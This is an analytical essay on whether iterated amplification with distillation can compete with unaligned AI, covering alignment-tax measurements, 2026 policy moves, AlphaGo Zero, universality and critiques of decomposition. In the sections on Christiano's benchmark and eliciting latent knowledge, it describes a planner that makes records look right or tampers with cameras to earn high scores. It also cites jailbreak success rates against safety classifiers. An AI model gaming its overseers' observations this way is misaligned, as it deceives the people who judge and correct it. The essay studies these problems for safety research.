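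He then asked how amplification, which he rated as decent on date and weaker on cost and performance, would do in such worlds. He answered explicitly only for a sudden takeoff. In that case, amplification only has to be good enough to start the rapid self-improvement, and he thought it was. Its higher cost would matter little, because the first project to get that far could attract huge investment, or a government might nationalise and fund it. The other two verdicts in the table follow from his ratings.

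| Scenario | What mostly decides control of the future | How amplification fares |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | Date | Well, if it is ready in time |
| Gradual economic takeover | Cost and performance | Poorly, since it is weaker on both |
| Final Conflict | Performance | Poorly, though its cost matters less |

Other safety methods rank differently. Kokotajlo thought that training the most advanced AI to have human values would probably take longer to get right but would then sacrifice little in cost or performance, so it suits a gradual takeover. AI designed to avoid having a large impact could also do well in that economy, but it would be of little use to a world leader who needs advice on making a large impact. He called these ratings "mere hot takes", and they are best read as illustrating how much the requirement can vary.

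The favourable verdict on amplification assumes that it will be ready in time. The person debating Kokotajlo pointed out that this depends on solving inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. Kokotajlo answered that the same problem could delay nearly every method based on current machine learning. That is a fair defence of amplification against other safe methods, but it does not address competition from a developer who skips the problem and deploys anyway.

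Christiano preferred to treat cost and performance as one thing, with good reason, since a system at half the price can often do twice the work for the same money. Combining them also simplifies amplification's position. The method then has one advantage, how soon it could be ready, and one weakness, its combined cost and performance.

Kokotajlo also raised a worry about any plan in which aligned AI competes with unaligned AI. At least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by acting unethically in ways that aligned systems won't. If the competition is intense enough, this could gradually remove art, leisure and everything else people value from the economy. He thought the advantage might be small, and noted that the process takes time. But a very hurried race leaves too little time for alignment, so he concluded that the best hope might be a race in which how early a system is built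 matters moderately.

Christiano's case for low running costs assumed a gradual takeoff, which he may now think is less likely. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano had recently put the chance of a slow takeoff at only 40% in conversation. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If this second-hand report is accurate, he should now think it more likely than he used to that being late would be fatal.

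The world economy could double in a year while five companies stayed within weeks of each other, so fast growth would not guarantee that any developer has time to spare for safety. In that case a safe method could be somewhat expensive, but it would have to be ready at almost the same time as competing methods.

### What alignment has cost so far

Developers have measured some of these costs on real systems. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then had people rank the model's own answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as a reward for further training. People preferred the result to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and also preferred a version with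 less than a hundredth as many parameters as the original.

The team recovered much of the performance the model had lost on standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, though a few scores stayed below GPT-3's. The final training runs took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10^15 operations a second), or 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

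Christiano estimates that the cost of getting the same work out of AI halves each year. At that rate, a 1.8% increase in cost amounts to a delay of about nine days. Leike estimated that the first pass at the whole project took nine months. Most of the tax for this method was therefore calendar time rather than computation.

Larger models seem to lose less capability when trained with human feedback. Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), applied such training to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse at many standard tests, while the two largest improved when answering without worked examples and did about as well as before with them. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before this kind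 of training and 74.0% after it. But its confidence matched its accuracy less well after training, with the average gap on one set of questions rising from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

Christiano's sublinear test requires a falling tax, but these results are only suggestive evidence of one. Each comes from comparing a model with its own earlier version, and standard tests don't measure many of the things a model could lose.

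Results were less encouraging for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu, Ilhan and colleagues further trained open reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. One set of training examples paired each request with a very short thought and a refusal. It nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy on mathematics and science problems by about 31%. Another set, whose examples included full chains of reasoning, lowered accuracy by about 7% but left many more harmful answers.

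Few developers selling a reasoning model would accept a 31% loss. But the experiment used a deliberately simple procedure, with reasoning training first and safety training afterwards, and without the mixing that had helped InstructGPT. It shows how large the loss can be with a crude method. A company with more money and more at stake would try to find a method with a smaller loss before giving up on either reasoning or safety.

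Anthropic did something like that with a different kind of safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, describes separate models that watch a conversation and block dangerous content. In tests, the classifiers cut the share of attempts that got past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but they required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. By Christiano's measure, that much computation is worth a little under four months. Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and in January 2026 it described a new version that adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

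This case comes closer than the others to testing whether a company will pay for safety, because most customers gain nothing from a filter against weapons questions. Critics of the strict standard can cite the company's decision to accept a noticeable cost, though Christiano can reply that it then worked to remove most of that cost.

InstructGPT is much weaker evidence that developers will accept an alignment tax, since customers wanted models that follow instructions anyway. All of these methods deal with behaviour that people can judge. Amplification is meant for work they can't judge, and splitting up the reasoning may also reduce accuracy, so its tax could be much higher.

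### What developers and governments accepted in 2026

By late 2026, caution could mean giving up much more than a few per cent of computation. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

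A company that holds back its best product for a year gives up far more than Anthropic gave up by using its classifiers. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because both companies were only describing what they might do. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would reduce revenue but not necessarily make the company fall behind. A company can still use a withheld model to write code and do research, and so build the next one sooner, which might be nearly all that matters in a sudden takeoff. Stopping training would sacrifice a company's competitive position, and neither company had announced that it would do so.

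The US government has meanwhile obtained a small commitment from several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

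Since these companies take on the same duties at the same time, none of them is put at much of a disadvantage to the others. Christiano thought such arrangements would be easier to reach when safety costs little, and so far it does, because a team and an auditor cost very little compared with training a leading model. The accord shows that rivals will accept a small shared cost, but we can't infer from it whether they would accept a training method that made their models 10% worse, particularly if developers outside the accord did not use it.

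Laws could impose larger costs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three proposals before the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

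Required approval imposes the same kind of delay on every developer who sells in the United States, so a safe method that takes a few months longer is at less of a disadvantage. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to third parties, which would make unsafe methods more expensive. Suppose a safe method costs $40 million more and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3% to 0.5%. The safe method saves an expected $50 million in damages, so a developer who cares only about money would choose it. Liability works for accidents that a company can pay for, but it does little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no one to sue it.

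Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the transition to AI that makes human labour obsolete lasts only a year, the low end of Christiano's guess, it could be over before they take effect.

A bill also shows what burden its sponsors are willing to impose on others, not what a majority will vote for or a regulator will enforce once a rival country moves ahead. Better evidence would come from a developer that keeps a measurably costlier safe method for a year or more while a competitor without it gains customers. If other developers then copied the competitor, Christiano's strict standard would look necessary at that level of cost. If they kept using the safe method, their reason would matter, because a law or an agreement might hold them to it only as long as enforcement lasted, whereas developers who found the cost tolerable would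 need no enforcement.

The answer will probably also differ with the size of the tax, so one case with a 5% tax would be weak evidence about a 50% tax. Researchers could measure the tax separately by building safe and unsafe versions of the same system at several scales and comparing their performance, computation and delay. The outside auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire could supply some of these figures if the companies let them publish.

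## The case that decomposition plus distillation can keep up

Nobody could run iterated amplification literally, because the tree of helpers soon becomes enormous. Christiano and Ought knew this from the start. They hoped that distillation would provide the benefit of a huge team without the developer having to run one, and that the finished model would need about as much compute to run as any other model of its size.

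### The price of the full tree

In Ought's thought experiment, every worker has 15 minutes and can hand tasks to 100 helpers. With three levels of helpers below the person who receives the question, the number of tasks is

1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,101

At 15 minutes each, the tasks would take about 252,500 hours, or 29 years of round-the-clock work. One employee working 2,000 hours a year would need 126 years, and at $20 an hour the answer would cost about $5 million. With d levels of helpers and b helpers per person, the tree contains (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) tasks, so each extra level makes an answer about b times as expensive. A fourth level would bring the total to roughly 2,900 years of round-the-clock work.

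Some of the decompositions Ought had in mind are wasteful even by this standard. To interpret a sentence in a language that none of the workers speak, the tree might combine the meanings of all possible pairs of phrases. To calculate a probability, it might list every possible outcome, drop those that conflict with the evidence and rescale the rest, which is infeasible when there are many variables. In a 2018 talk, Ought accepted such methods because it never planned to run them in full. It compared the project to symbolic AI, an older approach in which people write out knowledge and rules by hand, and said the project's main advantage was that it could tolerate exponentially large computations.

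Automating most of the work would not be enough. If a model did 90% of the tasks in the three-level tree, people would still have about 101,000 left, which is more than 12 working years for one question. With a fourth level, they would have about 10 million tasks left. Ought concluded that a model has to replace whole branches of the tree at once.

### What distillation saves

Distillation replaces whole branches because, at each stage, a person works with a model that already stands in for all the levels below.

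Suppose a model needs 50,000 example sessions per round, each taking a person 15 minutes. A round then takes 12,500 hours of labour, no matter how many levels of helpers the model already stands in for.

| Levels of helpers behind an answer | Labour for one answer from the full tree | Total labour to train a model to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 12,500 hours |
| 1 | 25 hours | 25,000 hours |
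| 2 | 2,525 hours | 37,500 hours |
| 3 | 252,525 hours | 50,000 hours |
| 4 | about 25 million hours | 62,500 hours |

The labour needed to answer a question with the full tree grows exponentially with the number of levels, while the labour needed to train a model grows by a fixed amount with each level. For a single easy question, training takes far more labour than it saves. But by the third level, it takes a fifth of the labour that the full tree would need for one answer, and the model can then answer any number of questions with no further human work.

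This reduction depends on the assumption that 50,000 sessions are enough in every round. If each round needed a hundred times as many examples as the one before, training would become as impractical as the tree. Ought said in the talk that the amount of training data must not itself be exponentially large, but set the problem aside. It was later optimistic because experts who break down a problem are in effect writing a procedure for solving problems of that kind. A developer can apply the procedure to large collections of outside data to produce many more questions and answers. The developer can also start with a model trained on something else, such as predicting text.

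Mistakes could also build up. If each answer from a model has a 1% chance of being wrong, a person who relies on 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The person can ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers, but this uses some of the budget.

Ought expected that some domains would almost certainly be impossible to distill efficiently. For example, a big enough tree could decode an encrypted message by trying every key, but there is little reason to expect a network to guess the key in one step. This need not make the method uncompetitive, because a model trained in the ordinary way could not guess the key either. To be competitive, the distilled model only has to match what direct training could have produced from similar resources. Ought similarly said it aimed to keep improving the slow system until the fast model had learned everything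 it could.

A reader of the talk asked why anyone would split up a question that experts could answer together in ordinary conversation, if the developer then throws away the tree of sub-questions and keeps only the final answer. The experts would be more efficient. The reader accepted that decomposition makes sense for tasks too hard for a person, which is what Christiano wanted it for. For easier questions, the case for small steps is mainly about safety. According to Ought, very short exchanges are easier to imitate and remove some openings for manipulation. They also take extra labour.

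### What developers still pay for in training

Distillation doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce the training targets. Ordinary supervised learning uses answers that already exist, but in amplification the developer has to run the model on several subquestions to get each answer. In the 2018 experiments on algorithmic tasks by Christiano and colleagues, this took about twice as much computation per question, although training took no longer because a second machine produced the targets in parallel. The factor would be higher if each session involved many more subquestions.

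Christiano's estimate of how fast AI costs fall implies that doubling the computation for a whole training run would cause a delay of about a year. But developers might not need amplification for the whole run. If they trained normally for the first 95% and used amplification only for the last 5%, doubling the computation for that last part would raise the total by 5%.

A company that wants a model to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document must also train it on all the subquestions people ask along the way, such as whether two components draw on the same power supply. This uses some of the model's capacity on questions no customer cares about, and the designer has to choose the mix of questions carefully. However, most of the work in answering questions about a long document lies in understanding the document, so Christiano and colleagues had the model process each context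 once and reused the result for many questions. This made training about ten times faster in their experiments.

The rounds can overlap. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps of the process at the same time, which should reduce the delay from having many rounds.

Imitation may be too weak for the distillation step. Ought later said it should have explained distillation in terms of reinforcement learning, because a developer would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive. The overseer's judgement matters much more with reinforcement learning, because the model can exploit anything the overseer overlooks.

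### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind had already shown with AlphaGo Zero that a similar loop could produce an exceptionally strong system. Christiano drew the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* in October 2017, days after DeepMind published its results.

AlphaGo Zero searches a tree of possible moves from the current board, the replies to each move, the replies to those, and so on. The tree is too large to search completely (Quanta Magazine, 2017), so the program uses two learned functions to guide 1,600 steps of search before it moves. One gives a probability for each move, and the other estimates who will win from a given position.

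Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 30% and move B only 10%. After 1,600 steps, the search finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later and settles on B. Training then raises the network's probability for B in positions like this one. This makes the search in the next game stronger, because it begins with B already looking promising and can spend the same 1,600 steps examining what happens after B.

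In amplification, the person with helpers takes the place of AlphaGo Zero's search, and the model that learns to predict their answers takes the place of its network. Christiano thought that if advanced AI resembled AlphaGo Zero, developers could put a safe form of amplification directly into that design. They would then not have to give up a leading technique to be safe, which was one of his conditions for competitiveness.

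The comparison with AlphaGo Zero gives less support to the claim that a finished model can answer in one pass. AlphaGo Zero still searches before every move rather than simply playing the network's first choice, and in the 2017 essay Christiano described a system that also calls its model many times before it acts. A product built this way would still need part of amplification's extra computation for every question. How much computation it could save by skipping the search depends on how much of the search's skill the network has learned.

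Amplification's lack of an outside score may also make it less stable. A commenter pointed out that even a simulated Go game between two bad players has a winner, and this result keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the later experiments.

There is also no gap in Go between playing well and doing what the developer wants. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, noted that people judge a Go program on a single scale. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore good evidence that repeated improvement and distillation can produce ability, but no evidence that alignment survives the process. Christiano hoped that letting an almost aligned system think for longer would preserve alignment, but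 he did not think AlphaGo Zero's kind of search would do so if someone used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world.

### The system that a safe version has to match

The unaligned benchmark that Christiano described in March 2018 has three parts, which the developer trains together:

- A predictor learns from the AI's past actions and observations to forecast what it will observe after any sequence of actions.
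- A reward model learns to predict how people would score such sequences. People see the sequences that look most promising to the system and rate them.
- A planner, trained in roughly the same way as AlphaZero, searches for actions whose predicted results would get a high score.

A hospital might use such a system to run its pharmacy. The predictor forecasts stock records and camera images for the coming month, the planner tests thousands of ordering schedules against these forecasts, and the reward model gives higher scores to schedules that lead to full shelves and no complaints. Christiano thought it plausible that, with powerful enough networks, such a system could decisively outcompete people.

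He also thought it would end badly. People can't follow the reasoning behind a long, complicated plan, so they have to judge it by the observations it leads to. There are usually more ways to make the stock records look right than to keep the right medicines on the shelves, and the planner searches for whatever scores best. People could instead reward the AI for leaving them in control, but they can only see whether they appear to be. The networks could also learn goals that fit the training data but differ from what people want, and then pursue them in unfamiliar situations.

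Christiano proposed three main changes:

1. A person with AI helpers scores the plans, so that the scores reflect what the AI knows about each plan and not only what someone can see on a screen.
2. The developer uses amplification to train the predictor as well, instead of simply fitting an opaque model to the recorded observations.
3. The developer trains every part of the system to avoid terrible behaviour in the worst case as well as to do well on average.

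The changed system could compete with the original only if its predictions were at least as good as those of a directly trained predictor, the worst-case training did not hurt average performance, and the whole process added little overhead to training.

Christiano's case was strongest for the condition on overhead. The savings from distillation support it, as does the point that choosing subquestions is easier to learn than answering the whole question. But nobody had tried the method on a realistic task with real people, so he could only hope that the total overhead would be small.

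Christiano had little more than hope that the condition on worst-case training could be met. He suggested several techniques, such as adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that make a model behave badly and then trains it to behave well on them. He had not shown that any combination would work, let alone without any disadvantage in ordinary use. In *Prize for probable problems*, published the same year, he listed unattainable worst-case guarantees among the problems that might make his approach fail.

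One commenter on the AlphaGo Zero essay thought the penalty would be large. A developer who must trust every distillation step can use only the training methods that people know how to make safe. A rival could copy the whole amplification procedure, drop that restriction and probably end up with a stronger system. The commenter imagined OpenAI, on a fixed budget, needing some number of years to build human-level AI by any means, and estimated how much longer an aligned version would take if distillation used only supervised learning made safe:

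| Time needed, as a multiple of the unrestricted project | Commenter's probability that this would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 60% |

The commenter made clear that these figures are guesses, and they leave out forms of distillation that might do better. But the argument behind them does not depend on the numbers. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* conjectures more broadly that AI that lacks the leading algorithms, objectives or training data will suffer a major competitiveness penalty. Christiano was more hopeful in 2017, when he put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless versions of the best trial-and-error learners at "perhaps as high as 50%".

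### Universality

The condition on predictions is the hardest to meet. A directly trained predictor can use any pattern that improves its forecasts, whether or not a person could explain it. To do as well, the amplified system, a team of people and models working in small steps, has to find everything such a predictor could learn.

Ought made its question about trees of short tasks more precise by asking whether there is a simple procedure such that, for every task and every other method, some number of 15-minute sessions lets the procedure solve the task at least as well as the other method. If there is, human ability is above what Ought called a universality threshold. Ought considered even this version imprecise, because people can't always tell which of two solutions is better.

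Despite Ought's doubts, there is some reason to think the threshold is within reach. Workers in a tree can carry out any computer program by following its instructions one at a time. As Ought pointed out, this means that a tree fails to solve a problem only when short tasks cannot find the right program. Workers can also use part of their budget to choose a method. A worker who has to predict next winter's demand for a medicine might ask one branch of the tree which forecasting methods work best, then ask another branch to apply the answer. They could even ask how best to compare forecasting methods. Ought thought trees would need this kind of reasoning to compete with every other systematic approach.

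*Capability amplification* describes the same goal in terms of a chain of systems. One system is reachable from another if a series of systems connects them, each no better than the amplified version of the one before. If every useful system is reachable from a person, amplification can reach any of them through small improvements. Christiano was fairly optimistic that a person who thought for long enough could become superhuman by current standards, but recognised that amplification also requires the thinking to follow a particular structure.

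None of this limits the resources required, since n could be astronomically large. Christiano's own definition, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), takes them into account by comparing an overseer with a computation C, such as training and running a neural network. Christiano wanted the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than C. The overseer is universal if, for every such C, we would trust the overseer's beliefs over any that we could reasonably attribute to C.

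He made "trust" more precise with the formula

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here 𝔼 stands for our own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those we attribute to the computation. X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is almost any information about the two sets of beliefs. The formula means that, given any such information, our best guess about X is the overseer's.

Suppose the hospital wants to know how many vials of insulin it will have at the end of the month. The overseer expects 400, but the predictor's internal workings suggest 250. If the overseer is universal, we should still expect 400, because the overseer has already accounted for whatever led the predictor to 250. If learning the predictor's figure would lower our estimate, the predictor has information that the overseer has missed.

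Universality matters for both safety and competitiveness. Suppose the planner finds a schedule that will leave the shelves empty but make the records look full. If the planner has information showing this, a universal overseer has it too and gives the schedule a low score. Suppose instead that the planner finds an excellent schedule that depends on a subtle pattern in suppliers' deliveries. An overseer who cannot see the pattern won't reward the schedule, so the planner has no incentive to use the pattern to help the hospital, and a rival who just rewards good results will get the better schedule.

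Christiano argued informally that an overseer could keep up with several kinds of computation. If a model works by deduction from learned rules, the overseer can check how well the rules explain past data, come to believe them and make the same deductions. If one system designs another and has good reason to trust it, an overseer who understands the first system can trust the second for the same reasons.

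A detailed physical simulation is harder, because the overseer has to work out which of the simulated atoms make up a person. Christiano hoped that finding this correspondence would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He worried most about methods that work well but have no explanation that people could follow. He called his discussion of one such method "pretty speculative", though it left him more optimistic. The main point of dispute became whether there is knowledge that decomposition cannot reach at all.

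These arguments mostly concern an idealised overseer that can search perfectly for the most useful argument or advice. A real overseer would need help, such as tools for inspecting the model or training that lets the overseer and model share what they have learned. Christiano thought none of the practical versions he described was plausibly universal without an additional mechanism. An informal argument therefore supported the condition on predictions only for the idealised overseer, and it was still a hope that a real one could meet it.

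Even universality would leave some overhead. Christiano was aiming for results in which an overseer with budget kn matches a computation with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 1.2 and the overseer had to check all of the model's work, oversight would take 1.2 times as much compute as the work itself at every scale. To pass Christiano's sublinear test, the developer would also have to consult the overseer on a shrinking fraction of the model's work as systems grew.

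The benchmark's central problem was still open almost four years later. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) began with nearly the same design, a predictor of camera images and a planner that looks for futures people will like. Some of the planner's plans would tamper with the cameras. The predictor would have information about the tampering, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu were still looking for a way to train a model to report it.

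## The case that human-style decomposition falls short

A large enough tree of workers can carry out any computer program one instruction at a time, so it is hard to name a question that no tree could answer. One objection to human-style decomposition is that the tree would be slower than a directly trained model. Another is that the tree would lack something it needs that adding workers could not supply. A third is that it would find the answer only by running a program its workers don't understand.

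A slower method can still be competitive if it isn't too much slower. Christiano told Filan that Ought hoped to break down arbitrarily complex tasks "potentially at a very large slowdown", most of which distillation would then have to remove. In a 2018 exchange, he and Yudkowsky both ruled out a slowdown by a factor of a million. Yudkowsky would consider a factor of about 20, but Christiano thought that even a factor of 10 would almost certainly doom the method. If the cost of AI halves every year, as Christiano later estimated, a factor of 10 puts a developer about three years and four months behind, and a factor of a million, 20 years.

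### Facts that nobody can work out

Suppose someone asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is. A worker who doesn't know could ask one helper how many levels the tower has and another how high each level is, but someone must have learned those facts too. Christiano used this example in a 2021 conversation with Filan, and said the only way to find out is to go and look, or maybe to simulate the Earth from the dawn of time. A neural network can answer because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors, stores many such facts in the network during training.

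A tree could split up the learning as well as the question, but this would take a huge amount of work. Suppose a rival trains its model on a trillion words of text. The tree could divide the same text into a billion passages of 1,000 words and give each to a worker, who reports anything in it about the height of the tower. Christiano thought it quite realistic that enough people could draw their own conclusions from all the training data, but at 15 minutes a passage, this would take 250 million hours for one question.

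Distillation would normally remove such overhead, but it can't here. Amplification sends the subquestions to the model itself. The hardest task the model can do breaks down into easier tasks that it can also do, and eventually into tasks that a person can do alone. Learning does not break down this way, because a worker near the top of the reading tree would have to ask something like "What do the first ten million passages say about iron towers?", and the distilled model would have to answer from memory. An ordinary network trained on the same text may be able to give the tower's height as 330 metres without being able to identify which passages mentioned it. The developer would therefore have to train a model that retains its training data in far more detail than the rival's model does.

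Christiano concluded that a separate search for useful facts would have to run alongside the decomposition, which is the idea behind imitative generalisation.

A developer could also start with a model that has already learned to predict text, and only then use amplification. The helpers would already have learned the height of the Eiffel Tower, and the developer could easily train them to report it because anyone can look it up. But this approach doesn't work for everything the model has learned. For example, nobody can look up whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt, even if the model has learned enough to make a well-founded prediction.

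### Skills that come from experience

Experts also have skills that they can't fully explain. The usual example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down nearly 3,900 results, many of which he said came to him in visions. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), by Alex Zhu, retells a story about a puzzle. On a street of n houses numbered from 1, the house numbers on one side of house x have the same total as those on the other side. The task is to find n and x, given that n is from 50 to 500. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. When a friend asked how he had done it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to mind.

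A tree of workers can solve the puzzle as stated. The condition simplifies to

x² = n(n + 1)/2

so each worker can take one value of n and check whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. Of the 451 values, only n = 288 works, and it gives x = 204.

Trying out values of n would not give the workers Ramanujan's general solution, because it would not lead them to think of continued fractions. One way to write the solution uses the fractions 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, which come from cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at different points. In each fraction, the numerator is 2n + 1 and the denominator is 2x. Once someone has suggested this, the workers can easily check it. For example, 577² is 332,929, one more than twice 408², as the condition requires.

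Zhu made the same distinction using Ramanujan as an example. Mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of Ramanujan's results, so reasoning in explicit verbal steps seems good enough for checking them. But Zhu saw no reason to think such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results. If HCH is universal, it should know everything that an AI theorem-prover with Ramanujan's style of reasoning knows, but Zhu doubted that it would.

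One commenter thought HCH might manage this by working out why the theorem-prover's methods succeed and then reasoning in the same way, but doubted that this would be quick, because understanding a convoluted algorithm can require new theory. The number of steps needed might grow faster than in proportion to the size of the computation, or even faster than any polynomial. If it grew with the square, understanding a computation of a million steps would take a trillion steps, a slowdown by a factor of a million. Christiano was aiming for a constant factor such as 1.2, so this would be a failure even though the tree would eventually find the answer.

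The same commenter noticed that if the approach succeeds and the overseer understands everything the model is doing, training the model is a way of programming it by hand through many small adjustments, and ordinary programming might be more efficient. Machine learning is so useful partly because it finds methods that nobody has had to understand.

Another reader of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought people exaggerated Ramanujan's strangeness and that he probably didn't think in a wholly different way from other brilliant mathematicians. If so, a method that can imitate today's Fields Medal winners should be able to imitate him. That may well be true, but then the talent comes from the person being imitated, not from the decomposition. Imitating people also doesn't help with skills that a directly trained model has and no person does.

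The essay *Intuition* explains why hiring an expert helps only up to a point. It argues that nearly all the steps in anyone's thinking are hidden from the thinker, so intuition is not a special mode of thought. People have no access to how their brains catch a ball or see that 8 × 5 is 40, but they speak of intuition only when they can't explain the result afterwards. Each person therefore has mental operations, which the essay calls primitives, that produce answers without any conscious steps, such as a chess master's sense of how promising a position looks. Every tree depends on such operations, because at each point some worker has to draw a conclusion from the helpers' answers.

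People mostly acquire new primitives through talent and long experience. If mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, a figure the essay treats as folklore, that is 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes. The worker in the last session has only the notes earlier workers left, not the feel for the subject that one person would have developed over those hours. Workers can pick up small skills during a session, and a tree of experts starts with a good set of primitives, but the essay concludes that this set cannot grow much.

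The argument is weaker for the distilled model than for the workers. A network that trains on millions of the tree's answers can learn patterns in a subject that no worker knows, as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to recognise good moves from its own slow search. But this only makes the model faster at finding answers that the tree could already find or at least recognise.

A skill can also take up far more space when described in words than it does in a neural network. Christiano gave Filan the example of an image classifier that has learned that a particular kind of curve often belongs to a book. Someone could write this down, but searching through possible descriptions would be harder than searching through possible networks. This would probably make the method much slower, and for a skill with millions of such associations, it may be too slow to use in practice.

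### Handing work over

Workers who take over an unfinished task have to read about it before they can do anything useful, and must leave notes for whoever comes next. A participant in a 2019 discussion of factored cognition said that sessions need to be long enough that people don't spend all their time picking up and passing on context. If handing over a state of mind takes a lot of time or effort, a chain of people who each think for ten minutes may behave very differently from one person who thinks for 1,000 days.

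A thousand days of continuous thought is 144,000 ten-minute sessions. Suppose each worker spends four minutes reading notes and two minutes writing them, which leaves four minutes for the problem. The chain then needs 360,000 sessions, or 2.5 times as many. Distillation might offset this overhead. But if the project grows until the essential notes take twelve minutes to read, no worker has time to work on the problem, and adding more workers doesn't help.

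A tree can avoid this by giving different parts of the notes to different helpers, as long as somebody can tell which parts belong together. Suppose an engineer with 20 years at a company reads about a change to a train's braking software and remembers a supplier's letter that makes the change dangerous. In a tree, one worker reads about the change and another reads the letter, so neither knows both facts. The tree could compare every pair of documents, but if the company has 10,000 of them, that would take about 50 million sessions. If the danger only becomes apparent from three documents together, there are about 167 billion combinations. A good index would greatly reduce these numbers, but whoever writes it has to anticipate what will matter.

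Longer sessions would reduce these losses. The participant in the 2019 discussion saw the time limit mainly as a way to save money, since a billion examples of people thinking for ten minutes are easier to collect than a billion of people thinking for 1,000 days. A developer therefore has to choose between more expensive training data and workers who understand less of the whole problem.

In a later dispute, a critic said that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly humans divide up problems. The reply was that groups regularly do things no individual can, despite the bureaucracy, and that copies of one person would have less office politics. A developer could also design one elaborate way of working together and reuse it for every copy. One participant pointed out that production lines and competitive markets divide work very well, but that a general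 alignment method has to divide every problem it meets, and a single problem that people can't divide might ruin the result.

Comparisons with companies can't settle whether human-style decomposition falls short. Employees have their own ambitions, so companies are a bad model of what could go wrong in an amplification tree. Employees also remember what happened yesterday, so a company's performance overstates what a tree can do.

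### Can small workers have large ideas?

In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky described workers who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop existing. He asked how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way to train neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes without writing out the enormous table of numbers that describes it. Someone without calculus can understand a second derivative as acceleration. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because he knew of no similar everyday comparison that would let such a person use it in a design. Even if one exists, that person would be very unlikely to think of it.

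The system could still invent the technique if the workers followed the instructions of an AI program that they did not understand. Yudkowsky compared this to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. The workers' good intentions would then no longer protect anyone, because they could not tell whether the program was using the technique for good or ill. Yudkowsky borrowed an image from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man producing Chinese sentences by following rules without understanding the language. Such a man could not use those sentences to order the food he likes.

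Christiano replied that systems become dangerous because of specific optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. He said he had never argued that a system with well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He agreed that if the workers end up running an unaligned search, the original problem returns.

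He accepted that amplification can't be more capable than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time. But he believed that people, even those with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky thought some systems stop improving. He imagined a Go-playing network whose moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A developer could train a second network to reach in one step what the first reaches after 100 iterations, then run the second network for another 200, and so on. Repeating this stops helping once the original network has nothing more to add, because the new networks have no outside score showing which moves are better.

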